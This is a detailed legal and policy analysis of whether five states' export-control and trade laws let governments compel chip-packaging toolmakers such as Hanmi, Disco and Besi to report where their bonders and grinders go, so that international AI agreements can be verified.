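# Legal powers of Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria to make chip-packaging toolmakers report

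## The companies, the information sought and what it takes to compel it

Chip packaging is the stage of semiconductor manufacturing that turns finished wafers into usable parts. Machines thin the wafers, cut them into individual chips, stack the chips or set them side by side, and join them into one component. The processors that train and run artificial intelligence depend on an advanced form of packaging, and a few companies in South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria build many of the machines for it. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI want to know where chipmaking machines go, and the companies that sell and service the machines have most of this information. Their home governments could try to compel them to report it, mostly under export-control laws.

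### What packaging tools do and who makes them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory. To build a stack, a manufacturer fixes a finished memory wafer to a rigid carrier, grinds down the back until the wafer is thinner than a sheet of paper, removes the carrier and cuts the wafer into chips. A bonder then picks up each chip, aligns it over the one below and joins the two. The usual machine is the thermocompression (TC) bonder, which bonds the chips under high temperature and pressure (Digital Today, 2026). Newer hybrid bonders join copper pads directly, without solder, which allows finer connections and a thinner stack.

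The processor needs similar machines. In the layout called 2.5D, the graphics chip and several HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with wiring in it. The Korean company Hanmi showed bonders for this job in Shanghai in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). In September it took five types of bonder to Taiwan's largest chip trade fair (Financial News, 2026).

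A "packaging tool" here means any machine that thins, cuts, aligns, stacks or bonds finished chips or wafers. A "toolmaker" is a company that builds and services these machines. Six toolmakers matter most for the five states.

| Toolmaker | Home state | Main packaging tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | South Korea | TC bonders for HBM and for 2.5D packages |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | TC bonders; hybrid bonders in development |
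| Disco | Japan | Grinders that thin wafers; saws and lasers that cut them |
| BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi) | Netherlands | Hybrid bonders and other machines that attach chips |
| ASMPT | Singapore (headquarters) | TC bonders and hybrid bonders |
| EV Group | Austria | Wafer bonders, including machines that fix a wafer to its carrier |

Hanmi leads the TC bonder market with 71.2 per cent of revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, according to the research firm TechInsights. SEMES, Samsung's Korean equipment subsidiary, had 13.1 per cent. Asia Business Daily got these figures from Hanmi and published them in *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). Hanwha Semitech is a major supplier of TC bonders to the memory maker SK hynix, and Besi is strong in hybrid bonding, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm.

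The markets for these tools are small. Hanmi's revenue of $247.7 million at that share implies a world market for TC bonders of about $350 million over nine months. In hybrid bonding, Besi (2026) reported with its 2025 results that it had received orders for more than 150 systems in total, from 18 customers, which is few enough for a government official to track in a spreadsheet.

### Why a verifier would want the toolmakers' records

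A verifier is an international organisation or government that checks whether states are keeping an agreement. If the agreement limits AI hardware, the verifier has to account for new chips as they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, and think this is feasible because so few companies do the critical work. Three firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier processors need, so inspectors could go to those companies' plants.

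Toolmakers' records would help with the harder case, an undeclared plant. Such a plant needs bonders, and most bonders come from companies that know who bought them. If a toolmaker shipped forty machines and inspectors can find only thirty-six in declared plants, the verifier can ask about the other four. Visits by the toolmaker's engineers can also help reveal an undeclared plant, because machines that place chips to within a few micrometres or less need calibration and spare parts.

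How much this adds today is less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide. They expect that to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, and they say that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would then strengthen the controls. Besi's hybrid bonders also serve makers of optical and consumer parts, so counting bonders gives a rough upper limit on what a plant could produce but little information about what it did produce. The count would miss machines from toolmakers outside the five states. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that determine whether a verifier ever sees a toolmaker's files.

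Several published proposals would use records from the chip supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt development towards AI much smarter than humans. The paper, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, includes the full text of a draft treaty. Article VI would require monitoring of HBM fabrication, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. It would also forbid any party to sell or transfer AI-chip manufacturing equipment unless the treaty body, which would receive the reports, authorises and tracks the transfer. Even a sale between two member states would need the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council.

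Article VI has two gaps that affect toolmakers. First, the draft leaves the precise definition of the relevant hardware to an annex that nobody has written. It is therefore unclear whether a bonder or a grinder would count, though it would be odd to monitor packaging but not the machines used for it. Second, the draft tracks equipment only when it is sold or transferred. If a toolmaker delivered a bonder three years before the treaty, the article would cover it only through monitoring of the plant that houses it, which would not help if the plant is secret. The draft goes much further for large clusters of AI chips. Article V requires each state to submit a register of them with locations and, where available, serial numbers, and to renew it at least every 90 days. A register of packaging tools could follow that model.

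*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related measure, chain-of-custody records, in which firms would document each transfer and storage of components along the AI chip supply chain. It pairs these records with chip plant inspections that include inventory audits.

No AI treaty with duties of this kind is in force. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and as of September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis. Japan has signed the convention.

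The diplomatic moves of late 2026 do not amount to a verification regime either. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union initially signed a declaration asking the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. Singapore signed it, but the United States and China did not, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen in November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The two leaders also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

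Washington has planned to press the G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The British prime minister wants an AI "pact" at the G20 summit of November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Enikos' Greek summary of reporting by Politico. For now, a government that wanted toolmakers' records would have to rely on its existing laws.

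### Shipments, installed-base records and service visits

Toolmakers hold three kinds of information that a verifier might want, and the chance that a government already has a copy differs greatly among the three kinds.

Shipment records show what the toolmaker sold, to whom, when, and to which address. Its sales and logistics departments keep the contracts, invoices and transport papers. The state already has some of this information from customs declarations and, if the machine needed an export licence, from the licence application. These records don't always show where a machine will be used. The buyer on the invoice may be a contractor working for another company. In a January trading update, Besi (2026) attributed much of its growth in orders to Asian subcontractors that package chips for data centres. A large buyer can also have plants in several countries. Micron, which buys HBM equipment,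 was preparing packaging or HBM production in Singapore, Idaho, Hiroshima and Taiwan in 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). TrendForce also reported rising orders for TC bonders from Chinese memory makers.

An installed-base record lists which machines are at which customer site. Toolmakers normally keep one, by serial number, because they sell spare parts and upgrades and have to honour warranties. Besi, for instance, could tell its investors that one leading maker of logic chips had six production lines containing 30 of its hybrid bonders. The record's accuracy depends on the toolmaker's contact with the customer. It becomes outdated if the owner sells a machine to a dealer, or moves it and has its own technicians reinstall it. The customer knows where the machine is, but the toolmaker's home government normally has no copy of the record.

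During a service visit, the toolmaker's engineers install, repair, calibrate or upgrade a machine at a customer's site. They usually write a report giving the date, the machine and the work done, and the customer may keep a copy. Toolmakers often run service through local subsidiaries near their customers' plants, so the reports may never pass through head office. In export-control law, "technical assistance" covers repair, maintenance, training and similar support to a foreign user. Where a statute requires a licence for such assistance, an authority may learn of a visit in advance. Otherwise it has no routine reason to hear about one.

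### The legal terms

An export licence permits an exporter to send particular goods, software or technology to a particular recipient. The state publishes a list of the goods, software and technology that need a licence, called "listed items". Only some packaging tools are listed items. Licensing also gives the authority information, because the applicant has to describe the buyer and the intended use, and the authority may attach conditions, such as requiring the exporter to confirm delivery. Its weakness for a verifier is that, unless a condition requires otherwise, the authority looks at the transaction only once, before the machine leaves.

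A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its suspected end use or end user. An exporter typically needs the licence if the authority notifies it, or if it knows or suspects that the goods will serve a forbidden purpose such as a weapons programme. A catch-all control can therefore cover an ordinary grinder, but only when there is a particular suspicion about its end use or end user.

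Four other terms describe how an authority gets information from a company. A reporting order is a binding demand that a named company hand over specified information. A standing reporting duty requires companies to report without being asked, for example every quarter or whenever they deliver a machine. A record-keeping duty requires a company to keep transaction documents for a set number of years. It doesn't itself give the authority any information, but without it a company might already have discarded the documents when a reporting order arrives. In an inspection, officials enter the company's premises and examine or copy its books, which lets them check its answers against the original records.

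In each of the five states, an authority needs a basis in statute to compel a company to report any of this information. Without one, a minister may still ask a toolmaker where its bonders are, but the toolmaker may decline. Answering voluntarily could breach its contracts, because chipmakers guard the layout of their production lines and commonly bind suppliers to confidentiality. A lawful order usually excuses the disclosure, at least before the courts of the toolmaker's own country.

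Even with a treaty, a country would generally need a domestic statute to make companies report on packaging tools, because treaties bind states. Such a statute, called an implementing act, turns the state's obligation into obligations for companies and people.

### Six questions and a sample order

Statutes on trade and security differ in wording and age. Six questions make it possible to compare them.

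1. Whom can the authority order? A power over exporters or licence holders may miss the foreign subsidiary that employs the service engineers.
2. About which items? If the power covers listed items alone, an unlisted machine is out of reach unless a catch-all control applies to it.
3. About which facts? A narrow power extends to documents about an export that the company already has. A wider one makes the company answer questions, and perhaps find out what it does not yet know.
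4. For which purpose? Legislatures grant powers for stated ends, and a court may strike down an order that serves another. An inquiry into a suspected illegal export is a different matter from a census of every bonder a company ever sold.
5. With what penalty? Hanmi made an operating profit of 251.4 billion won in 2025, by Digital Today's account, and a small fine would weigh little with such a company against the anger of a major customer.
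6. May the authority pass the answer abroad? Officials often work under secrecy rules that protect business information. A government could know exactly where the machines are and still have no right to tell a treaty body.

An invented case gives these questions something to work on. A toolmaker sold four bonders to a chip plant in a third country, meaning neither the toolmaker's home state nor the state that wants the information. The plant's owner later moved one of the four to another site. The toolmaker's engineers visited three times in the past year. Its home government now orders the toolmaker to state, within 30 days:

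- the buyer of the four bonders and the site to which the toolmaker delivered them;
- the present location of each machine, by serial number;
- the date of each service visit and the work the engineers did.

The case leaves open whether the bonders are listed items, because that depends on the machine and the state. If they are listed, the authority may find most of the first answer in its own licence files. If they are not, there may be no licence file, and the authority must base the order on a power that does not depend on the list.

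The toolmaker can easily meet the second demand for three of the machines, but the fourth, a bonder, has been moved. If the toolmaker's engineers recalibrated it after the move, its new address is probably in the installed-base record. Otherwise the toolmaker may not know the address, and getting it depends on whether the statute lets the government make the toolmaker ask the customer. Even then, the customer is a foreign company located abroad and has no obligation to the toolmaker's government to reply.

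The third demand concerns work done entirely abroad, possibly on machines that left the home state years earlier and without a new export that would bring the visit under a licence. The order covers dates and tasks but not the engineers' names, which avoids most questions of personal-data law. If a local subsidiary employs the engineers, though, the visit reports may be on a server in the third country, and the subsidiary must obey that country's secrecy laws as well as its parent's instructions.

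## Which packaging tools are on export-control lists

The sample order left open whether the four bonders were listed items. An official would have to settle that before drafting a real order, because many export-control powers to demand records cover only companies that export listed items. In Korea, for example, exporters have had to sign an undertaking to check the buyer, consignee and end user, and to consult the licensing authority if doubts arise, even after the sale. In July 2026 the trade ministry proposed putting that duty into the text of its rules, according to the law firm BKL's briefing *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The duty applies to exporters of "strategic items", the Korean term for listed items, so a toolmaker has no such duty for an unlisted bonder.

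Japan has added a lot of chipmaking equipment to its list since 2023, and Korea planned to do the same in September 2026. None of the additions described below is a bonder, a grinder or a dicing saw. I have not checked the current lists of the European Union, the Netherlands, Austria or Singapore, so I don't know whether packaging tools are controlled in those three countries.

### How a list entry works

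Most of these lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states agree on a list of arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. Each member puts the agreed items into its own law. Korea follows Wassenaar and several similar regimes for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods, according to the Korean chapter of the legal guide Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025). The EU's common list is Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which applies in the Netherlands and Austria, and member states can add national entries.

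Korea and the EU use the same style of numbering, in which category 3 is electronics and the letter B marks production and test equipment, so chipmaking machines have numbers such as 3B001. *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), an EU regulation that survives in British law, begins entry 3B001 with machines for epitaxial growth, which means growing a crystal layer on a wafer. The first machines it lists are those that can lay down a material other than silicon with a thickness that varies by less than 2.5 per cent across at least 75 millimetres. The EU has since replaced this regulation, so the old text does not show what the EU lists today.

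An entry normally combines a type of machine with technical thresholds like these. One of a company's machines can therefore be controlled while another of the same type is not, and a government can change which machines are controlled without naming a new type. Japan did this in May 2025 with an entry for etchers, machines that remove material from a wafer. The entry had covered etchers with gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and at least 20 separately heated zones. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) changed these figures to 500 milliseconds and 10 zones, which brought more machines under control, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025). An entry for bonders would probably need a threshold too, perhaps for how accurately the machine places one chip on another.

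### Japan's list

Japan's list has three layers. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export specified goods. A cabinet order names broad classes of goods, including equipment for making or testing semiconductors, and a ministerial ordinance gives the exact specifications. METI can therefore add a machine by amending the ordinance alone. It published draft additions on 31 March 2023, and the final rules took effect on 23 July. The Japanese government could probably list Disco's grinders within months and without a vote in parliament.

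Japan's 2023 amendment added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export-control list, raising the number of categories from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023). The same paper reports that the United States had restricted exports of such equipment to China in October 2022 and then asked Japan and the Netherlands to do something similar.

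METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), sorts the 23 types into six groups: eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. None of the groups is for packaging. Nakagawa and colleagues write that the additions include equipment for "back-end" processes, a term that usually means packaging and testing, but their own table of the 23 types has no bonder, grinder or dicing saw. Their remark is therefore weak evidence that Japan controls these tools.

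METI has amended the list several times since then. The September 2024 changes, set out in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), adjusted the thresholds for some of the 23 types and added a scanning electron microscope for imaging chips. They also added technology for designing and making chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced structure. METI left out technology for qualifying or maintaining chipmaking tools, so a service engineer who passes on only that kind of information needs no licence under this entry.

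The May 2025 amendment came closer to packaging. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias link the layers of an HBM stack, and manufacturers must etch deep holes for them. METI listed etchers designed to make these holes if they remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, keep depth variation across the wafer to 2 per cent or less and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. It also listed a type of etcher that exposes the buried ends of the vias from the back of the wafer. One condition is that the machine can correct uneven wafer thickness, which METI defines as the variation left after grinding or polishing. Japan thus controls a machine that works on thinned wafers, but the amendment doesn't mention the grinders that thin them.

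The same amendment added design software for combining several chips in one component, if it can plan the layout and design or simulate the chips and the package together. METI officials clearly had advanced packaging in mind in 2025, so they are unlikely to have forgotten bonders and grinders, although the ministry gives no reason for leaving them out.

The next changes, most of which took effect on 14 February 2026, concerned chips and materials. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) describes a simpler test for AI processors, based on computing performance alone and no longer on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The electronics changes added no chipmaking machines.

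These amendments are good evidence of what Japan has added since 2023, because they come from the ministry that writes the list. They are weaker evidence about the ten categories that were already on it. Those ten could include a bonder or grinder entry, and ruling that out would require checking the full current ordinance.

If Japan listed a packaging tool, its government would learn about more than the machine's sale. The semiconductor-equipment entries cover parts and accessories, so spare parts sent to a foreign plant could also need a licence. Nakagawa and colleagues add that the 2023 controls cover technology for using the listed machines, which could bring some of the instructions that engineers give customers under licensing.

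However, the ministry would not necessarily see every shipment in advance, because an exporter with good internal controls can get a bulk licence that covers many exports. For the 23 types, general bulk licences are available for trusted destinations such as the United States. For China, the exporter needs either an individual licence or a specific bulk licence, which covers repeated sales to one established customer. The licence files would therefore be most detailed for the destinations that Japan trusts least. A verifier counting every bonder in the world would also need delivery records for the other destinations.

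### Korea's list

Korea's list matters most for TC bonders because Hanmi leads that market. The dual-use list is Annex 2 of the Public Notice on Export and Import of Strategic Items, which the trade ministry issues under the Foreign Trade Act. Separate industrial statutes also protect certain semiconductor technologies, but their lists cover know-how rather than goods such as bonders.

On 13 July 2026 the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources announced the draft amendment that contains the new exporter duty. It invited comments until 12 August and planned to put the rules into force on 1 September. The draft renumbers the Korean entries for chipmaking equipment from 3B901–3B904 to 3B501–3B504 and adds new items. BKL names the following additions:

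- equipment for epitaxial growth of silicon or silicon-germanium (3B501.a.1);
- lithography equipment outside the existing entry 3B001.f.1 (3B501.f);
- pellicles, the thin films that protect the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography (3B501.m);
- eight kinds of deposition equipment, including machines for atomic layer deposition, cobalt plating and tungsten filling (3B501.n).

All of this equipment is for making wafers or the masks used on them, and none of it bonds, thins or cuts finished wafers. Many of the additions closely resemble equipment that Japan listed in 2023, such as machines that deposit ruthenium from organometallic compounds or fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with insulating material. Korea seems to be catching up with that list, which also had no packaging group. The additions that BKL names do not include the etchers for through-silicon vias that Japan added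 in 2025.

This evidence is weaker than that in the Japanese documents. BKL says the draft adds these machines "in particular", so it may add others, and BKL doesn't say what the old entries 3B901–3B904 already covered. The official annex would settle both points, but there is no confirmation from it that Korea leaves packaging tools out.

Whether the amendment took effect is also unconfirmed. BKL published its briefing on 4 August, four weeks before the planned effective date. Yoon & Yang, another Korean law firm, reviewed export-control enforcement on 4 September in *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026) but did not mention the amendment. Without the ministry's final notice, anyone drafting an order to Hanmi would have to check both sets of numbers.

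### Five tools against five lists

The table shows what is known for each type of tool. For Japan, "no entry found" covers only the amendments that took effect between July 2023 and February 2026, and for Korea, only the additions in BKL's summary of the 2026 draft. A tool marked this way may still be listed elsewhere.

| Tool | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
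| Thermocompression bonder | No entry found | No entry found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hybrid bonder | No entry found | No entry found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Wafer bonder | No entry found | No entry found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Thinning grinder | No entry found | No entry found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Dicing saw | No entry found | No entry found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

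Several control lists have not yet been checked. For the Netherlands, these are the current Annex I of the EU regulation and the Dutch national measure on advanced chipmaking equipment. For Austria, they are the same Annex I and any national entries Austria may have. For Singapore, it is the list in the strategic goods order. The semiconductor-equipment entries of the Wassenaar list also remain unchecked, and they matter for all five states because an entry there would probably appear in most of the national lists too. The missing information matters most for Besi, ASMPT and EV Group, because it is still unknown whether their home states (the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria) list packaging tools.

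A packaging tool could also fall under an entry written for something else. In February 2026, Japan added equipment containing large programmable chips, which users can reconfigure with software after purchase. METI sets the threshold at 1.8 million inputs across the chips' logic tables, and gives the example of a circuit board with two chips, each containing 150,000 six-input tables. Korea's draft has a similar item, 3A502.i. A bonder may well contain programmable chips in its control electronics, but Japan exempts equipment in which these chips are fixed to perform a specific function, as they normally are in a machine controller. Few packaging tools are therefore likely to be covered this way, but a toolmaker would have to check each model.

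### What catch-all controls add

If Hanmi's bonders and Disco's grinders are unlisted, only a catch-all control could bring them into the licensing system, and each state's law specifies which risks trigger that control. Korea's control mainly concerns weapons of mass destruction. The 2016 text of the Foreign Trade Act tied it to these weapons and to missiles, and in September 2026 Yoon & Yang still described it as covering unlisted goods that could help someone develop, make, use or store such weapons and their delivery systems.

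Chambers lists four situations in which a Korean exporter needs a catch-all licence:

- The exporter knows that the buyer, consignee or end user intends to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction.
- The exporter has reasonable grounds to suspect this, based on circumstances set out in the Act.
- The ministry or another competent authority notifies the exporter in writing that a licence is necessary because of such a risk.
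- The customer is a "restricted end-user".

The first three would rarely apply to a plant that stacks memory for AI processors. Such a plant makes a commercial product, and even a processor for an ordinary military system would not be a weapon of mass destruction.

Controls also depend on the destination. Korea keeps a separate list of catch-all items, and KOSTI, the Korean trade-security agency, tells exporters in its *자가판정 시스템 이용 매뉴얼* (2026) to check that list for shipments to five countries of concern. In the draft amendment, the form for classifying catch-all items lists Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus. China is not among them, although Chinese memory makers have been ordering more TC bonders.

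Korea can extend this list quickly. After the invasion of Ukraine, the number of catch-all items for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026, according to Yoon & Yang. Korea could presumably add bonders for another destination, but unless it also changed the statute, it would have to explain how they relate to weapons of mass destruction.

The restricted end-user rule gives the government more freedom. It covers people under United Nations sanctions, entities the export-control regimes have flagged, and anyone the trade minister designates for reasons of international peace or national security. The minister could therefore designate the operator of a suspected secret chip plant without first showing a link to nuclear or chemical weapons. Hanmi would then need a licence to export even an unlisted bonder to that operator.

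Japan's catch-all is broader in one respect, since it covers conventional weapons as well as weapons of mass destruction. Both appear in the title of the notice on catch-all procedures, which METI amended in November 2025 (METI, *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について*, 2025). Japan has also been tightening the conventional-weapons part. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that works with exporters on security controls, reports that its industry committee submitted comments during that process. The difference could matter for packaging tools because advanced processors have obvious uses in drones, missiles and military computing. A Japanese official could more easily justify requiring a licence for a grinder bound for a military chip plant than a Korean official could for a bonder going to the same place. Neither could use this argument for a plant that supplies only civilian data centres.

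We have not checked the catch-all rules of the EU, the Netherlands, Austria or Singapore, so we don't know whether Besi, EV Group and ASMPT face a test closer to Korea's or Japan's.

Even a broad catch-all control would give a verifier only a partial record. Ordinary sales to well-known chipmakers probably account for most of the machines a verifier would want to count, but they arouse no suspicion and so leave no licence file. The control also does not apply to past sales. If Korea designated the owner of the four bonders in the sample case today, the original sale would still have no licence file, but the toolmaker would need a licence for its next transaction with that owner. The ministry could then learn from an application to export spare parts that the machines were still running.

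## Korea: the Foreign Trade Act and the strategic-industry laws

A verifier also needs answers from toolmakers whose products need no export permit. Korea's main power to demand those answers, Article 48 of the Foreign Trade Act, covers only people who hold export permits and people who exported controlled goods without one. It therefore probably does not let the trade ministry question Hanmi about a bonder that is not on the export-control list.

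The wording discussed here comes from an unofficial English translation of the Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), as the Act stood on 27 January 2016. The National Assembly has since amended the Act. As of October 2024, the last amendment was dated 20 February 2024, according to *K-Content Law*, a summary by KOCCA, Korea's agency for the content industries. The amended Act took effect on 21 August 2024, according to 김 and 류, Korean researchers who compared its penalties with those in the defence procurement law.

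Some article numbers have probably changed. Daeryun's *Strategic Goods*, a poorly machine-translated law firm page, places the certificates for importing strategic items in Article 27, but the 2016 text has them in Article 22 and uses Article 27 for the officials' duty of secrecy. The decree that carries out the Act still had an article on data requests under trade treaties in October 2024, according to a list of its articles from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2024), so the matching Article 9 of the Act very likely survived. Article 5 had kept its number and title in the June 2022 list from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy (2022). The current wording and amounts in Articles 48 and 59 are unconfirmed, and anyone drafting a real order would need to check both in the Korean text.

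### Article 48 step by step

Under the 2016 text of Article 48, the minister can order reports from holders of export permits and from people who exported or tried to export controlled goods without a permit. A company that sells an unlisted machine to an ordinary customer is in neither group, because the sale needs no permit.

If Hanmi holds a permit for something else, such as a listed component, the ministry could argue that Article 48 identifies people rather than transactions, so any permit holder must answer questions about all its exports. This argument is weak because the facts listed in the article (the importing country, the importer and end user, and the purpose of use) each describe a particular export. A court would probably expect the questions to concern the export that needed the permit.

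The minister can also ask for further matters by notifying the company of them. For a listed bonder, how much of the sample order the minister could impose depends on this power. The list of facts already includes the buyer and the end user, but the minister would have to notify the company of the machine's present location and the dates of service visits as further matters. The ministry could defend asking for the location, because a machine that has moved may have a new end user or a new purpose. Service dates are harder to justify, although a visit is good evidence that a machine is in use and of who is using it.

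Officials may also inspect the company's books and premises. An inspection may be more useful to a verifier than the written report, because it could give officials access to the installed-base record and the engineers' visit reports, if Hanmi keeps them in Korea.

Under Article 59, a company that refuses to report pays at most 20 million won. At its 2025 rate of operating profit, Hanmi earns that in about 42 minutes, so it could pay rather than report. The ministry could not easily threaten the company's permits either, because refusing to report is not a ground for revocation under Article 24-3 in the 2016 text. That article allows the ministry to revoke a permit if the holder obtained it by fraud or other improper means, or if the international situation changes and raises concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Yoon & Yang also describe a ban of up to three years on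 exporting strategic items, but it is a sanction for exporting without a licence.

The 2024 amendment may have given the ministry a better way to require reports. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*, the National Assembly added penalties for companies that break the conditions of a permit. The decree now also has an article on conditional licences. If the ministry may set reporting conditions, it could license a listed bonder only if the seller agrees to report every relocation and service visit that it learns of. The company would accept the duty before it shipped the machine, and the ministry would not need to read the phrase "further matters" so broadly. This would work only for new exports that need a permit.

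### Whether a service visit is trade

The Act may cover a service visit even when it involves no shipment. Article 2 defines trade as the export and import of goods, of electronic items and of services that a presidential decree specifies. The Republic of Korea's *Enforcement Decree of the Foreign Trade Act* (2017), also in English translation, lists engineering services among them. It counts a service as an export when a resident of Korea provides it to a non-resident by a method that the minister has announced.

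A Hanmi engineer who flies from Korea to recalibrate a bonder in Taiwan seems to fit this definition, but there are two doubts. First, the decree covers services by a person who engages in the engineering business, and a court might read this as design and technical consulting rather than repairs by a manufacturer. The minister could remove that doubt by public notice, because the decree allows additions for other businesses with good export potential. Second, if Hanmi's local subsidiary employs the engineer, a non-resident company is probably serving another non-resident, so Korea has no service export to count.

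Even if the visit is trade, Article 48 applies only if the visit involves listed technology or comes under a catch-all control. The reporting power concerns controlled items, and most trade needs no permit.

Technology transfer is the more likely route. Article 19(2) treats transfers of listed technology as exports in cases that the decree specifies, and it extends this meaning to Article 48. It covers transfers from Korea to a foreign country, and transfers from a Korean national or company to a foreigner, whether in Korea or abroad. A Korean engineer could therefore export listed technology by explaining a procedure to a customer's staff in a foreign plant. The engineer's nationality could matter even if a foreign subsidiary pays the salary. But an engineer who realigns a machine without passing on anything listed has made no such transfer, and most routine visits are probably like this.

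The catch-all rule in Article 19(3) lists circumstances that should make an exporter suspect a weapons purpose. One is that the end user declines installation, maintenance or training, which would be strange for a machine as delicate as a bonder. Another is uncertainty about whether the goods will stay in the importing country. Both might well be present in a sale to a secret chip plant, but they count only as grounds for suspecting a link to weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

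### Records that exist without an order

The ministry can learn something about unlisted bonders from records the state already has. Article 15 lets the minister ask other agencies for information on exports and imports, including customs records, and those agencies must cooperate. This power applies whether or not a machine is listed, and it requires nothing from Hanmi. The records could show the exporter, date and declared destination of most shipments.

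The purpose of Article 15 may be an obstacle. It allows these requests for building a "platform" to process trade affairs, such as a system of trade statistics, and using the data to prepare an inventory for a treaty body is a different activity. The ministry could reply that other agencies may get the compiled information for the purposes of the Act, which include keeping trade in line with treaties. That argument is stronger for a count of bonders by country than for a list that identifies every buyer. Customs records also can't show where a machine went after delivery, and they show a service visit only if the engineers' parts or tools went through customs.

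Article 24-2 requires traders to keep certain documents for five years, and the Act defines "trader" broadly enough to include any exporter. The duty covers documents about permits and about requests for the authorities to decide whether an item is strategic. A toolmaker that requested such a decision on a bonder must therefore keep those documents even if the authorities decided the bonder was not strategic.

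Article 24-2 also covers other documents that the minister specifies by public notice. The minister could probably use this to make exporters of bonders keep contracts, delivery records and visit reports for five years. Hanmi might object that the article belongs to the Act's section on strategic items and cannot cover unlisted machines. The ministry should issue such a notice before a treaty takes effect, while companies still have the documents.

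The classification system also holds records, because exporters can check for themselves whether an item is strategic and register the result online, according to KOSTI's manual. The 2024 amendment allows the authorities to inspect classification results, Asia Business Daily reported. If this includes "not strategic" results, the ministry could examine the specifications of an unlisted bonder, which would help it set the right thresholds for a list entry. But each result covers a type of product, so it wouldn't show where individual machines are.

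One standing reporting duty already exists. Under Article 25, the minister may designate a company with good internal controls as a "self-compliance trader" and let it manage part of its own export control. The company must then report its exports of controlled items, and may lose the designation if it doesn't. The decree still had an article on these reports in October 2024. These reports would be a convenient model for regular reports on bonders, but today they cover only controlled items exported by designated companies.

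The draft rules of July 2026 would give the ministry another source of information about listed items. BKL report that an exporter would have to consult the licensing authority before answering a customer's request for consent to resell or re-export a strategic item. If the four bonders were listed, the ministry might therefore hear about a planned move across a border. It would hear nothing if the owner moved a machine within the same country or did not ask for consent.

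### Two treaty hooks, and a third that fits better

Article 9(1) lets the minister request data from public agencies, corporations and other organisations when this is necessary to honour "a treaty concerning trade" that Korea has concluded. The power isn't restricted to strategic items or permit holders. It covers corporations such as Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech, and their installed-base records could be "necessary data" if a treaty required Korea to report them.

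The main difficulty is whether the treaty would count as one that concerns trade. An agreement that only limits the computing power used to train AI models would hardly do so. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer, because its Article VI forbids unauthorised sales and transfers of AI-chip manufacturing equipment. The ministry could argue that a treaty concerns trade to the extent that it regulates exports, whatever its title. A toolmaker would answer that the treaty as a whole is about security and AI development.

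The toolmaker could point out that Article 11 lets the minister restrict exports to fulfil obligations under treaties in general, while Articles 5(4) and 9 refer to treaties on trade. If the legislature chose these words deliberately, "treaty concerning trade" must mean something narrower than any treaty that affects exports. This comparison rests on a translation, so a Korean lawyer would need to confirm that the distinction exists in the original. Negotiators could avoid much of the dispute by putting the rules on equipment transfers and reports in a separate trade protocol. Korea would still have to conclude the protocol as a treaty, so a political declaration would not be enough.

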